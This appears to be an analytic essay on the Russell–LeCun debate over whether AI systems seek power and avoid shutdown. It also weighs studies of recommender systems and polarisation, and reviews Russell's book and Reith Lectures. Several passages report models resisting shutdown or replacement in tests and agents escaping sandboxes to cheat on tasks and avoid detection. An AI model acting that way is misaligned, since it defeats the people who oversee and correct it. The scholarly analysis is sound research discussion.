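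LeCun's last reply was that a second machine, designed solely to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. This is the weakest of his five replies. He offered no evidence that specialised machines always win, and someone would still have to specify what counts as going rogue. That brings back the problem of writing a complete objective. Russell called the idea terrifying and said he supposed the National Rifle Association would approve. LeCun replied that he meant something like a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

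Later in the thread, Bengio worried that a very capable system might foil people's attempts to give it a harmless objective. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set the objective. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a neural network that learns to spot fakes produced by another. Bengio objected that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed one ends up producing a single kind of output that gets past it. This is quite close to Russell's worry, since a strong optimiser finds the gaps in whatever system evaluates it.

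### Zador's doubt about killing

Zador agreed with most of this but questioned whether disabling the human was the best plan. A robot that was not all-powerful, he argued, would risk retaliation if it attacked people, perhaps from other robots built to protect them. An all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to survive, including the force field. He concluded that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are "probably close to a set of measure 0", meaning that their probability is practically zero.

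Russell replied that switching off the human is the optimal solution in the MDP he had defined. He compared Zador's objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 on the grounds that one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador countered that a person asked for two numbers that add up to 4 could answer 642 and −638, which is correct but not natural or likely.

Zador had a point about the model, because Russell gave his robot only one way to avoid being switched off, so the optimal plan uses it. But Zador's alternative, a robot behind a force field, concedes much of Russell's argument. Everyone would stay alive, but nobody could stop the robot, and Russell answered that he was trying to avoid this too. The coffee argument supports a warning about losing control better than one about killing. Russell's choice of a button that switches off a human made the example memorable but also easier to attack.

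### Facebook's abandoned objective

LeCun then cited his own employer, Facebook, as an example of people correcting bad objectives. He wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate.

Russell said that this supported his point, since Facebook had stopped optimizing for clicks because they were the wrong objective. He argued that its platform was not especially intelligent but was extremely powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun had said that only very stupid people would put the wrong objective into such a machine, and Russell argued that LeCun's own company had done it. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because the company had taken measures against the bad side effects that appeared.

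The example weakens LeCun's second reply because it shows that careful people do make this mistake. Capable engineers at a rich company deployed an objective that the company later abandoned. The example also supports his third reply, since the engineers were able to replace the objective and the software did nothing to stop them. Neither man offered evidence about social media in the thread to show whether the old objective did the harm that Russell believes it did.

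Russell tried to extend the point to companies. LeCun had written that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such", and Russell answered with climate change. Nobody designed fossil-fuel corporations to threaten humanity, he wrote, but they pursued a fixed objective, profit, and outwitted everyone else for decades. This is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim but weaker evidence about machines, because by Russell's own account the companies anticipated global warming and planned around it, so people's choices were at least partly responsible.

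Near the end, LeCun listed what he and Russell might agree on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives, and must do so when bad effects appear. People should also be able to train a machine's objective easily by interacting with the machine, as parents do with children. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people somehow could not modify.

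Bengio had likewise said that the dispute came down to whether people could handle "value misalignment", the gap between a machine's objective and what people want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving it, while Russell was not willing to take such a risk. The figure was Bengio's own, but people who agreed on it could still disagree about what to do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion people is an average loss of eight million. Bengio also argued that as agents become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react, which LeCun's analogies with law and education do not account for. He also worried that someone greedy or foolish enough might deliberately release a dangerous system, which would not need to be superintelligent.

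LeCun's objections about timing have aged the worst. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. He thought that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) added a comparison from a book by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who wrote that robots still struggled with doorknobs, so worrying about their taking over was like worrying in the fourteenth century about traffic accidents. Seven years later, companies train AI agents to use software and complete tasks on their own, and those agents have broken into other companies' systems.

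### How likely is power-seeking?

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was trying to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence when the debate took place. He later wrote that both sides had been confused, although he often agreed with Russell and Bengio. He thought they should have discussed how likely it is, given a particular environment and some beliefs about the machine's objective, that seeking power is the best policy or that training will produce a machine that seeks it. Russell had shown that one objective leads a machine to disable the human, and LeCun had shown that another does not, but neither had addressed how common each kind of objective is.

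Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, answered part of this question. They defined an agent's power in a given state as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ *V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*) ].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the best possible plan would collect from there. The discount factor γ plays the same role as *g* in the coffee example, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A machine that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of the one random number it can get. A machine that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the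 better of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Here, "most" means that shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states produces at least as many versions that favour keeping options open as versions that favour giving them up. Shutdown closes off every option but one, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

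In a simpler example, which is not from the paper, a machine must choose permanently between being off and *n* other states, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The probability that being off is the best choice is then 1/(*n* + 1), which is a third with two other states and 1% with 99.

This supports Russell's point about avoiding shutdown but does not contradict Zador's point about killing, because most objectives can favour staying on even if hardly any favour killing people to do so.

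The theorem covers only machines that follow an optimal plan, which real ones rarely do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped this requirement and showed that similar tendencies appear in any "retargetable" decision-maker, roughly one that people can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as its goal. Their result covers many more kinds of machine, including some that choose badly.

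The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that counting reward functions proves less than it seems to. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Engineers would then have an easy way to make machines safe, unless a sensible machine would treat counting sheep as much the same as being off, in which case the number of states tells us little about what it will do. Thorstad also points out that a machine acts on the reward function it has, not on shuffled versions of it, so it will shut down if that function favours shutting down.

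Designers do not choose objectives at random, so a count of possible objectives predicts a machine's behaviour only if people have little control over which one it ends up with. LeCun thinks they have a great deal of control, while Russell thinks they have much less than they suppose.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad's larger complaint is that the usual argument assumes machines will pursue power because it would be useful for many goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A catastrophe would also require the machine to pursue power so far that it was willing to disempower humanity permanently.

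Russell gave the coffee robot no other values, which keeps the mathematics clean but means the example can't show what a machine with many values would do. Russell could reply that a machine with many values still has an incomplete list, and that an omission can matter greatly. Thorstad answers that modern systems learn a lot about human values from text. Russell's book imagines a machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which rejected it as causing unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that the model had information about what people would object to, but much weaker evidence of how a machine would behave in pursuit of a goal, since a machine can describe the right action in a conversation without taking it.

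In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much without information about the machine's final goals, because otherwise we can't always tell which of two options gives more power. He thinks it predicts more for a machine with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Russell worries most about such machines, though they are also the ones for which there is the least evidence.

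*The Veto Variable* contains a defence that doesn't depend on counting goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, being shut down early makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. The paper concedes that this shows only that the robot has an incentive to avoid shutdown, not that it will act on it. In the toy model at *p* = 0.5%, the robot still has a reason to disable the human, but that reason is too weak to outweigh one step of delay.

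Turner later warned against treating reward as a machine's goal. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that rewards adjust a network during training and that the trained network need not aim at getting them. He would call a system a reward optimiser only if, for example, it reliably chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. In 2023 he added a note saying that the essay was about one family of training methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly without using a model of the world to plan ahead. Others still disagree. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer known as Gwern argued that many kinds of reinforcement learning do produce systems that aim at reward.

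If Turner is right, both sides of the 2019 debate wrongly assumed that a trained machine pursues the reward its designers wrote. Russell's robot follows the optimal plan for that reward, but a robot trained with it might learn something else, such as a habit of walking to the kitchen. His "necessarily" is therefore too strong for real machines. The same problem weakens LeCun's safeguards, because a penalty written into the reward may not become one of the trained machine's goals.

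### What has happened since

In tests in 2025 and 2026, some leading models acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio suggests that self-preservation as an instrumental goal may explain some of this behaviour, perhaps reinforced by imitation of human writing. Thorstad replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the most thorough of these tests involved no serious harm and that clearer instructions largely removed the behaviour.

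The real incidents of 2026 are more relevant to LeCun's replies. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio says agents in the recent incidents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about these events (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents totally preventable.

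LeCun may be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the incidents. But the agents did exactly what people asked, with results they did not want, and Russell has warned about such machines since 2014. LeCun's explanation also undercuts his second reply of 2019, which assumed that anyone able to build very powerful machines would be competent enough to build in safeguards. By his account, one of the world's leading AI companies lacked that competence. However, the agents did not take control of anything that people could not take back, so the incidents don't show that correction fails when it matters most.

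### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has left Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and that even if they are better than people at research, "we will still be their boss". He expects human-level intelligence to take several conceptual breakthroughs, because he thinks language models understand the physical world poorly and cannot really plan.

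The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October 2026, called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI was not intelligent enough to control humanity. He argued that with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets, and that AI would improve gradually rather than leap suddenly to superhuman powers. He had made the same comparison to TIME, saying that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering and that nobody would have put a thousand people on an untested jet. The analogy works well for machines that fail visibly and one at a time, but less well for a machine that, unlike an aircraft, has a reason to hide its faults and behaves well in tests because it gains by passing them.

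LeCun made his sharpest recent statement on objectives in February 2026, in a dispute with Bengio. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bengio had proposed building AI systems that make predictions without any goal, modelled on an idealised scientist, because goals could give a system dangerous drives. LeCun replied that no system can do anything useful without an objective, in a post that the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He and Bengio agree that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but LeCun thinks this is because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wants "objective-driven" systems, which by construction can only fulfil the goals people give them, within safety guardrails they cannot break.

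Bengio, who mediated in 2019 and thought then that the problem might well be solvable, had since changed his view considerably, while LeCun's had hardly changed. LeCun's proposed remedy is close to what Russell calls the standard model. Russell's own design, in which the machine is uncertain of its objective, differs from both.

A guardrail that a machine cannot break is stronger than the penalty in the coffee example, because no amount of coffee can outweigh it. But it still covers only what its designers wrote down. A coffee robot that cannot harm a human could still put a force field around its off switch, unless its designers had also forbidden that.

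## Recommender systems as the present-day example

Russell uses the recommender systems that fill social media feeds to show that the problem he warns about already exists. In his account, platforms gave these systems a bad objective, such as clicks or time spent, and the systems damaged politics by pursuing it. He argues that a far more capable machine with a bad objective could end human control. He treats both as examples of the King Midas problem, in which a machine achieves the objective it was given but the result isn't what people wanted.

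Russell told the US Senate in July 2023 that recommender systems were an "early example". He acknowledged that they are very simple algorithms, though large corporations protect them, and said that more intelligent systems could protect themselves. The example therefore supports his claim that people give powerful machines bad objectives, but not his claim that machines resist correction.

### What Russell claims

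Russell told the senators that recommender systems have more power over what people read and watch than any dictator in history. He said that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" they raise engagement by "learning to manipulate the user through a long-term process of behavior change", which makes people's choices more predictable. The only work he cited for this was a simulation study he had co-written.

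Later in the same testimony, Russell dropped this caution and said that recommenders "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies". He repeated the claim without qualification that December in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), for a Senate forum.

The claim has four parts, and each could be true without the next:

- Platforms build recommenders to maximise engagement.
- What a recommender shows people can change what they like.
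- Recommenders learn to change people's tastes, because the changed users click more.
- The changed users are more extreme, so society becomes more polarised.

Russell appealed to common sense for the link to extremism, saying it suggests that people with extreme views and tastes are more predictable. That may be true of politics, but someone who watches only cricket highlights is also very predictable. A system designed only to make users predictable would therefore not particularly favor turning them into extremists over cricket fans.

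### Giving up clicks now for more clicks later

An example with invented numbers, which are not Russell's, shows what it would take for a recommender to learn manipulation. Feed A shows a user what she already likes and earns 0.5 clicks a step. Feed B shows her something else and earns only 0.3 clicks a step for the first five steps, while her taste shifts, then 0.7 a step after that. After *T* steps, with *T* at least 5, feed A has earned 0.5*T* clicks and feed B has earned 1.5 + 0.7(*T* − 5) = 0.7*T* − 2.

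| Steps | Clicks from feed A | Clicks from feed B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 12 |
| 50 | 25 | 33 |

Feed B does better only beyond ten steps. A recommender that maximizes immediate clicks will never choose it, because 0.3 is less than 0.5.

A system that plans ahead might choose feed B. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a click by a fraction *g*, as it did with the coffee robot's reward. Over an unlimited run, feed B is better when *g*⁵ is more than a half, which means *g* is above about 0.87.

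A company could also end up with feed B even if its software does no planning. If it tries each feed on a group of users for 20 steps and keeps the one with more clicks, it keeps feed B. If the trial lasts only eight steps, feed A gets more clicks, 4 to 3.6. Russell's claim therefore holds only if the recommender optimises for the long run or the company selects recommenders by long-run results. Real tastes must also shift as they do in the example, and the shifted tastes must produce more clicks.

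### The Berkeley simulation

The study Russell cited to the Senate was *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). Russell wrote it with two Berkeley colleagues and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked with him on the off-switch game. They noted that companies were increasingly optimising for long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning, and asked how this would affect users.

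The researchers tested this in a simulation. Each simulated user had a taste, represented as a direction on a circle, and picked items from the recommender's lists. Users gradually drifted towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. They also chose less randomly when their tastes were near certain directions, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there.

One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another long-term engagement. A third also optimised for long-term engagement but was penalised for pulling users away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed if it had shown them random items.

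| | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value of the chosen items by users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by moving users into one region of the circle, where they chose items that had no value to them by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly, which suggests that a feed can change people without any long-term strategy.

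The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-run system. Carroll and colleagues called this loss slight, but few companies would agree.

The simulation is only a proof of concept. The researchers acknowledged that they chose a setup in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. Their circle of tastes had no political meaning, so the simulation provides no evidence about polarisation. It supports Russell's cautious statement to the Senate but not his unqualified one.

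Measuring manipulation on a real platform is hard. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, a 2022 paper that cites Russell's point about predictability, explains why. Suppose a man clicks on more and more angry videos. His clicks look the same whether the recommender discovered a taste he already had, his taste changed for other reasons, or the recommender taught it to him.

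A direct test would give two similar groups of people different recommenders, one built for immediate clicks and the other for long-run engagement, and check months later whose tastes had changed and who had become easier to predict. None of the experiments described below did this. An outsider would struggle to run such a test because it requires control over how the platform trains its system, and Russell's complaint to the senators about company secrecy is strongest on this point.

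### What engagement ranking promotes

There is much better evidence that platforms rank posts by engagement and that engagement is a poor guide to what users value. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in September and October 2024. They compared the values posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, with the values users said they held. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm favoured among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own.

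Replies may explain the gap, since people often reply to posts they object to. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "like", so someone who argues with a post may receive more posts like it. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, who more often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally.

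If they are right, X is a good example of a misspecified objective but a poor one of learned manipulation. The system counts an angry reply as approval, and that error doesn't require a long-term plan to change anyone. Most of the harm Russell describes could come from this simpler fault, which would be easier to fix.

An earlier audit of Twitter points the same way. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets that the engagement-based algorithm picked with the newest tweets from the same users' feeds. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17. (A standard deviation measures how widely people or posts differ, and researchers usually call an effect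 of 0.2 small.)

The 2025 paper *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* combined a mathematical model with two controlled experiments. It found that rankings that both rewarded engagement and tailored results to each user led people to consume more extreme content.

Audits elsewhere have found political skews but not always their cause. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that X's default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party, and attributes the prominence of both political extremes partly to engagement and partly to unknown factors. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with fake accounts and collected over 280,000 recommendations. Accounts primed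 with Republican videos received a systematically different mix of partisan content from accounts primed with Democratic ones. Audits that use fake accounts can show what a feed recommends but not how it affects people's opinions.

### Whether feeds polarise people

Russell told the senators on 25 July 2023 that social media companies' secrecy made large-scale experiments impossible. Two days later, *Science* and *Nature* published results from several such experiments, which academics had run with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election.

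In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with one that put the newest posts first. The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months they were no less polarised on the issues and no less hostile towards supporters of the other party (*affective polarisation*).

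Two companion studies had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and detected no change in any of eight measures of attitude. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements for six weeks from the feeds of some of their nearly 63,000 participants and detected no effect on polarisation.

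These results are evidence against the simple claim that Facebook's algorithm was polarising its users in late 2020, but they don't rule out that it had some effect. A newest-first feed has its own faults. On Facebook, it cut uncivil posts by 43% but raised content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, from a low base, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. The participants had also used the algorithm before the experiment, and three months without it might not undo any earlier effects.

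Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested that last possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or newest-first feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on users' politics, much as on Facebook. Switching it on for people who had not been using it moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. These users also began to follow conservative activists. Users generally kept following such accounts after the algorithm was switched off, which helps explain why switching it off had so little effect.

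This experiment is the best evidence that a real feed can have a lasting effect on what people think and choose to see. But it doesn't support the rest of Russell's claim. Affective polarisation did not change, since the algorithm moved people towards one side rather than driving the two sides apart. The experiment also didn't show that X's system had learned to change people because doing so served its objective.

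Directly changing what people see in their feeds can affect their hostility toward the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or contempt for democracy. A browser extension then reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for one week of a ten-day study. People who saw far fewer such posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking may therefore promote politics in general rather than hostility, although the Twitter audit by Milli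 and colleagues suggests that it promotes both.

Stray and Baker, who work at CHAI, helped run the largest test of alternative rankings. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), they and their colleagues altered participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 election. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five substitutes, three of which had won a competition. One substitute, for instance, added news from reliable sources, and another promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage.

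Taken together, the substitutes reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, which would reverse about two and a half years of the average increase in the United States. Empathy with opponents and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one modest result could be due to chance, but all five substitutes moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi's team had found something similar.

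Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because politicians and journalists would adapt what they post, and because their extension could not change feeds on phones. That is plausible, and the same reasoning could defend Russell's claim against the null results, since an experiment on individuals can't detect a change in the whole political culture. But it only justifies more research and is not evidence that the effect exists. On present evidence, feeds can change people's views and make them slightly more or less hostile. Nobody has shown that recommenders learned to do this because it makes users predictable, or that they have polarised whole societies.

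### One problem or two

Russell treats the harms of social media and the risk of extinction as one problem. This lets him explain the danger of superhuman machines, which most people have never encountered, using feeds that nearly everyone has used. It also lets him answer people who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because he can say that both have the same cause.

The example has also brought together AI alignment researchers and social media researchers. Carroll's team took its penalty from work on preventing robots from causing side effects. Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli, who both worked with Russell on when robots should obey, co-authored the 2026 ranking experiment with many others. Epstein's team, which studies social media, describes X's fault in terms of value alignment. These projects produced measurements that neither group would probably have made alone.

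LeCun rejected the connection in his 2019 debate with Russell. According to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that the problems Russell described had "nothing to do with AI per se" and were matters of law, economics and policy. On this view, Russell mistakes a business decision for a technical fault, because Facebook's engineers could have chosen another objective at any time and the company kept the old one while it was profitable.

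Russell answered that economists were making essentially his point in other words. They call damage that a company does not pay for an *externality*, and he described externalities as things that are left out of an objective and harmed when a system optimises it. He added that the public cannot switch off a recommender that serves a profit-maximising company. He also thought the usual economic remedy, a tax, would fail, because a government can measure pollution but would find it very hard to put a price on changes to people's preferences. He therefore wanted designers to build "minimally invasive" systems, which leave alone anything whose value is unclear, and generally to avoid fixed-objective reinforcement learning in systems that deal with people.

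This is a good reply about the diagnosis, but a company still needs a reason to install the better system. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, the substitute feeds reduced daily use by about 22 seconds per person on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by 19 on X. The fault on X therefore looks partly technical, because a less divisive feed might also be better for business. Facebook would have to accept slightly less use, which is a question of incentives. In 2023 Russell asked the Senate for a law giving researchers access to the platforms, which is closer to LeCun's kind of remedy than to a new design.

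The substitute feeds also had the unplanned effect of slightly worsening users' reported experiences on the platforms. This slightly supports Russell's case, since people trying to correct a bad objective had left something out of the new one.

A harder objection is that studying feeds reveals little about the risk of extinction. Russell's larger fear is of machines that resist correction, which recommenders have never done. He answered in his Senate testimony that corporations now protect these systems, and that more intelligent machines would protect themselves. But whether machines will do that is the point in dispute, and no study of today's feeds can settle it. The 2020 election experiments therefore gave people little reason to change how much they worry about superhuman machines, and this would be true even if the experiments had found a large effect on polarisation.

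Social media supports one premise of the argument about extinction, that competent people can give an influential system a poor objective, but it neither strengthens nor weakens the other premises.

The comparison with recommender systems fits language models even less well, because nobody chose the goals they may have absorbed. In his December 2023 statement, Russell said that language models pose a different risk of manipulation from social media.

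## The book, the Reith Lectures and the objections they drew

Russell presented his argument to the general public in *Human Compatible* (October 2019) and the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures. Other scientists answered him in reviews, essays and debates. Some thought superhuman machines were too far off to worry about, while others thought such machines would not behave as he feared.

### The book and its comparisons

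*Human Compatible* has ten chapters and 352 pages. In the first three, Russell explains what intelligence is in people and machines, which benefits to expect soon, and which breakthroughs superhuman AI still needs. The next three cover deliberate misuse of AI, the danger of machines that are too capable, and the arguments of people who dismiss that danger. The last four set out his alternative, which is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He put most of the technical material on search, logic, probability and learning into appendices, so a reader can follow the main text without mathematics.

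Russell relies heavily on comparisons for readers who have never written a program. One is the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now survive only as long as people let them. Russell asks whether humans can keep control of their own future alongside machines more intelligent than they are.

The gorilla comparison is a good argument against the idea that a dangerous machine must be hostile, since people did not need to hate gorillas to ruin their prospects. It is less useful for predicting what machines will do, because people design their machines, while gorillas had no say in what humans would want. Russell's whole proposal depends on that difference.

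Russell also compared the arrival of superhuman AI to that of aliens, building on the 2014 newspaper article, which had imagined aliens announcing that they were coming. In his version, they email humanity to warn that they will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply. This is a good joke about complacency, but it gives no reason to think the aliens will do any harm. It also assumes a known arrival time, which nobody has for superhuman AI.

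Russell had learned to be careful about giving dates for superintelligent AI. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, Dihal (2020) retells a story from the book about a World Economic Forum meeting where Russell estimated, strictly off the record, that it might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph published his remarks with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

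### What reviewers made of it

The Guardian, Forbes, the Daily Telegraph and the Financial Times put the book among the best of 2019, according to SCAI. John Gilbey, who teaches in the computer science department at Aberystwyth, called it an important text in Times Higher Education. He highlighted Russell's view that the danger of people growing helpless because machines do everything for them probably needs a cultural remedy, not a technical one. James McConnachie of The Times found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy, but thought the book fascinating.

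Dihal, who studies how people imagine AI, found the book unusually clear and surprisingly funny, but she thought too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about matters such as algorithmic injustice. Russell ends his chapter on the AI debate with a blogger's suggestion that a couple of bright people should start on the problem. Dihal agreed, as long as it really was only a few. Few people worked on the problem in 2020, so she and Russell differed little in practice.

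David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, was harsher in *Nature*. In the extracts on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, he praises the book's attention to ethics but calls its account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". Leslie writes that Russell defines intelligence as success in achieving objectives and then all but admits that this definition is not enough. Leslie thinks the real control problem is reining in the people who build AI under that definition.

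The inconsistency matters less than Leslie suggests. Russell's warning depends on machines being very effective at reaching their goals, whether or not we call them "intelligent". But the definition does affect whether such machines are likely, since skill at one kind of task may not carry over to everything else.

Among AI researchers, the most prominent hostile response was a newspaper essay by Melanie Mitchell, discussed below. Russell described a more flattering response in 2020, when he said a former president of the AAAI had written to him that everyone had thought he was nuts five years earlier, but that he had been right. Russell did not name the writer, and one letter that he chose to quote is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thought.

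### The four Reith Lectures

The BBC broadcasts the Reith Lectures every year in memory of its first head. Russell was the first computer scientist it chose to give them, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). Anita Anand chaired the series, which aired on Radio 4 and the World Service, according to Prolific North's *BBC Reith Lectures on living alongside AI*.

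Russell gave the first lecture, "The biggest event in human history", at the British Library in London, with Nick Bostrom in the audience. According to Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), he argued that people who give a superintelligent machine the wrong objective start a conflict they are bound to lose. He also described what success could bring, including a respectable standard of living for everyone on Earth. He said that general-purpose AI was still a long way off, and Church Times' *Radio review* (2021) noted his assurance that the frightening future was not imminent.

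His present-day example was social media. A New Statesman review (2021) quotes his claim that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable" to recommender algorithms, and adds that everyone had witnessed the results. This shows how persuasive the example was, but the evidence for it was still thin when Russell repeated it to the Senate in 2023.

The second lecture, in Manchester, was about weapons that find and kill people without human supervision. APC, an international network of internet-rights groups, highlighted Russell's points that such weapons don't require general-purpose AI and that some already existed. He wanted governments to regulate them before they became common.

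Russell's Edinburgh lecture was about jobs. Economists had long dismissed the idea that machines cause lasting unemployment as a fallacy. The World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a short summary in a party magazine, reports that Russell disagreed and used the example of a paintbrush to explain why. *Human Compatible* gives the example in full. If the only brushes are as thin as a hair, painting a house takes thousands of years of work, so nobody hires a house painter. With a brush a centimetre wide, the nobility can afford it. With a ten-centimetre brush, most homeowners can, and thousands of painters have jobs. With rollers and spray guns the price falls again, but most people who want a painted house already have one. When one person supervises a hundred painting robots, hardly any painters are left.

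Suppose, for illustration, that a new brush is twice as wide and halves the price of painting. The trade then needs more painters only if customers order more than twice as much work. If they order three times as much, it needs one and a half times as many painters, but if they order only one and a half times as much, it needs a quarter fewer. The same technology can therefore create jobs for decades and then destroy them, so past experience is a weak guide.

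Customers who save money on painting spend it on other things, which normally creates work in other trades. Russell acknowledged this but expected general-purpose AI to reduce employment in virtually all sectors, leaving displaced workers with no other sector to move into. The only near-term remedy he could offer was redistribution. Global Player's *AI in the economy*, a description of the broadcast, raises a problem that redistribution would not solve: if Keynes was right that people are born to strive, what will they do when machines do most of the work?

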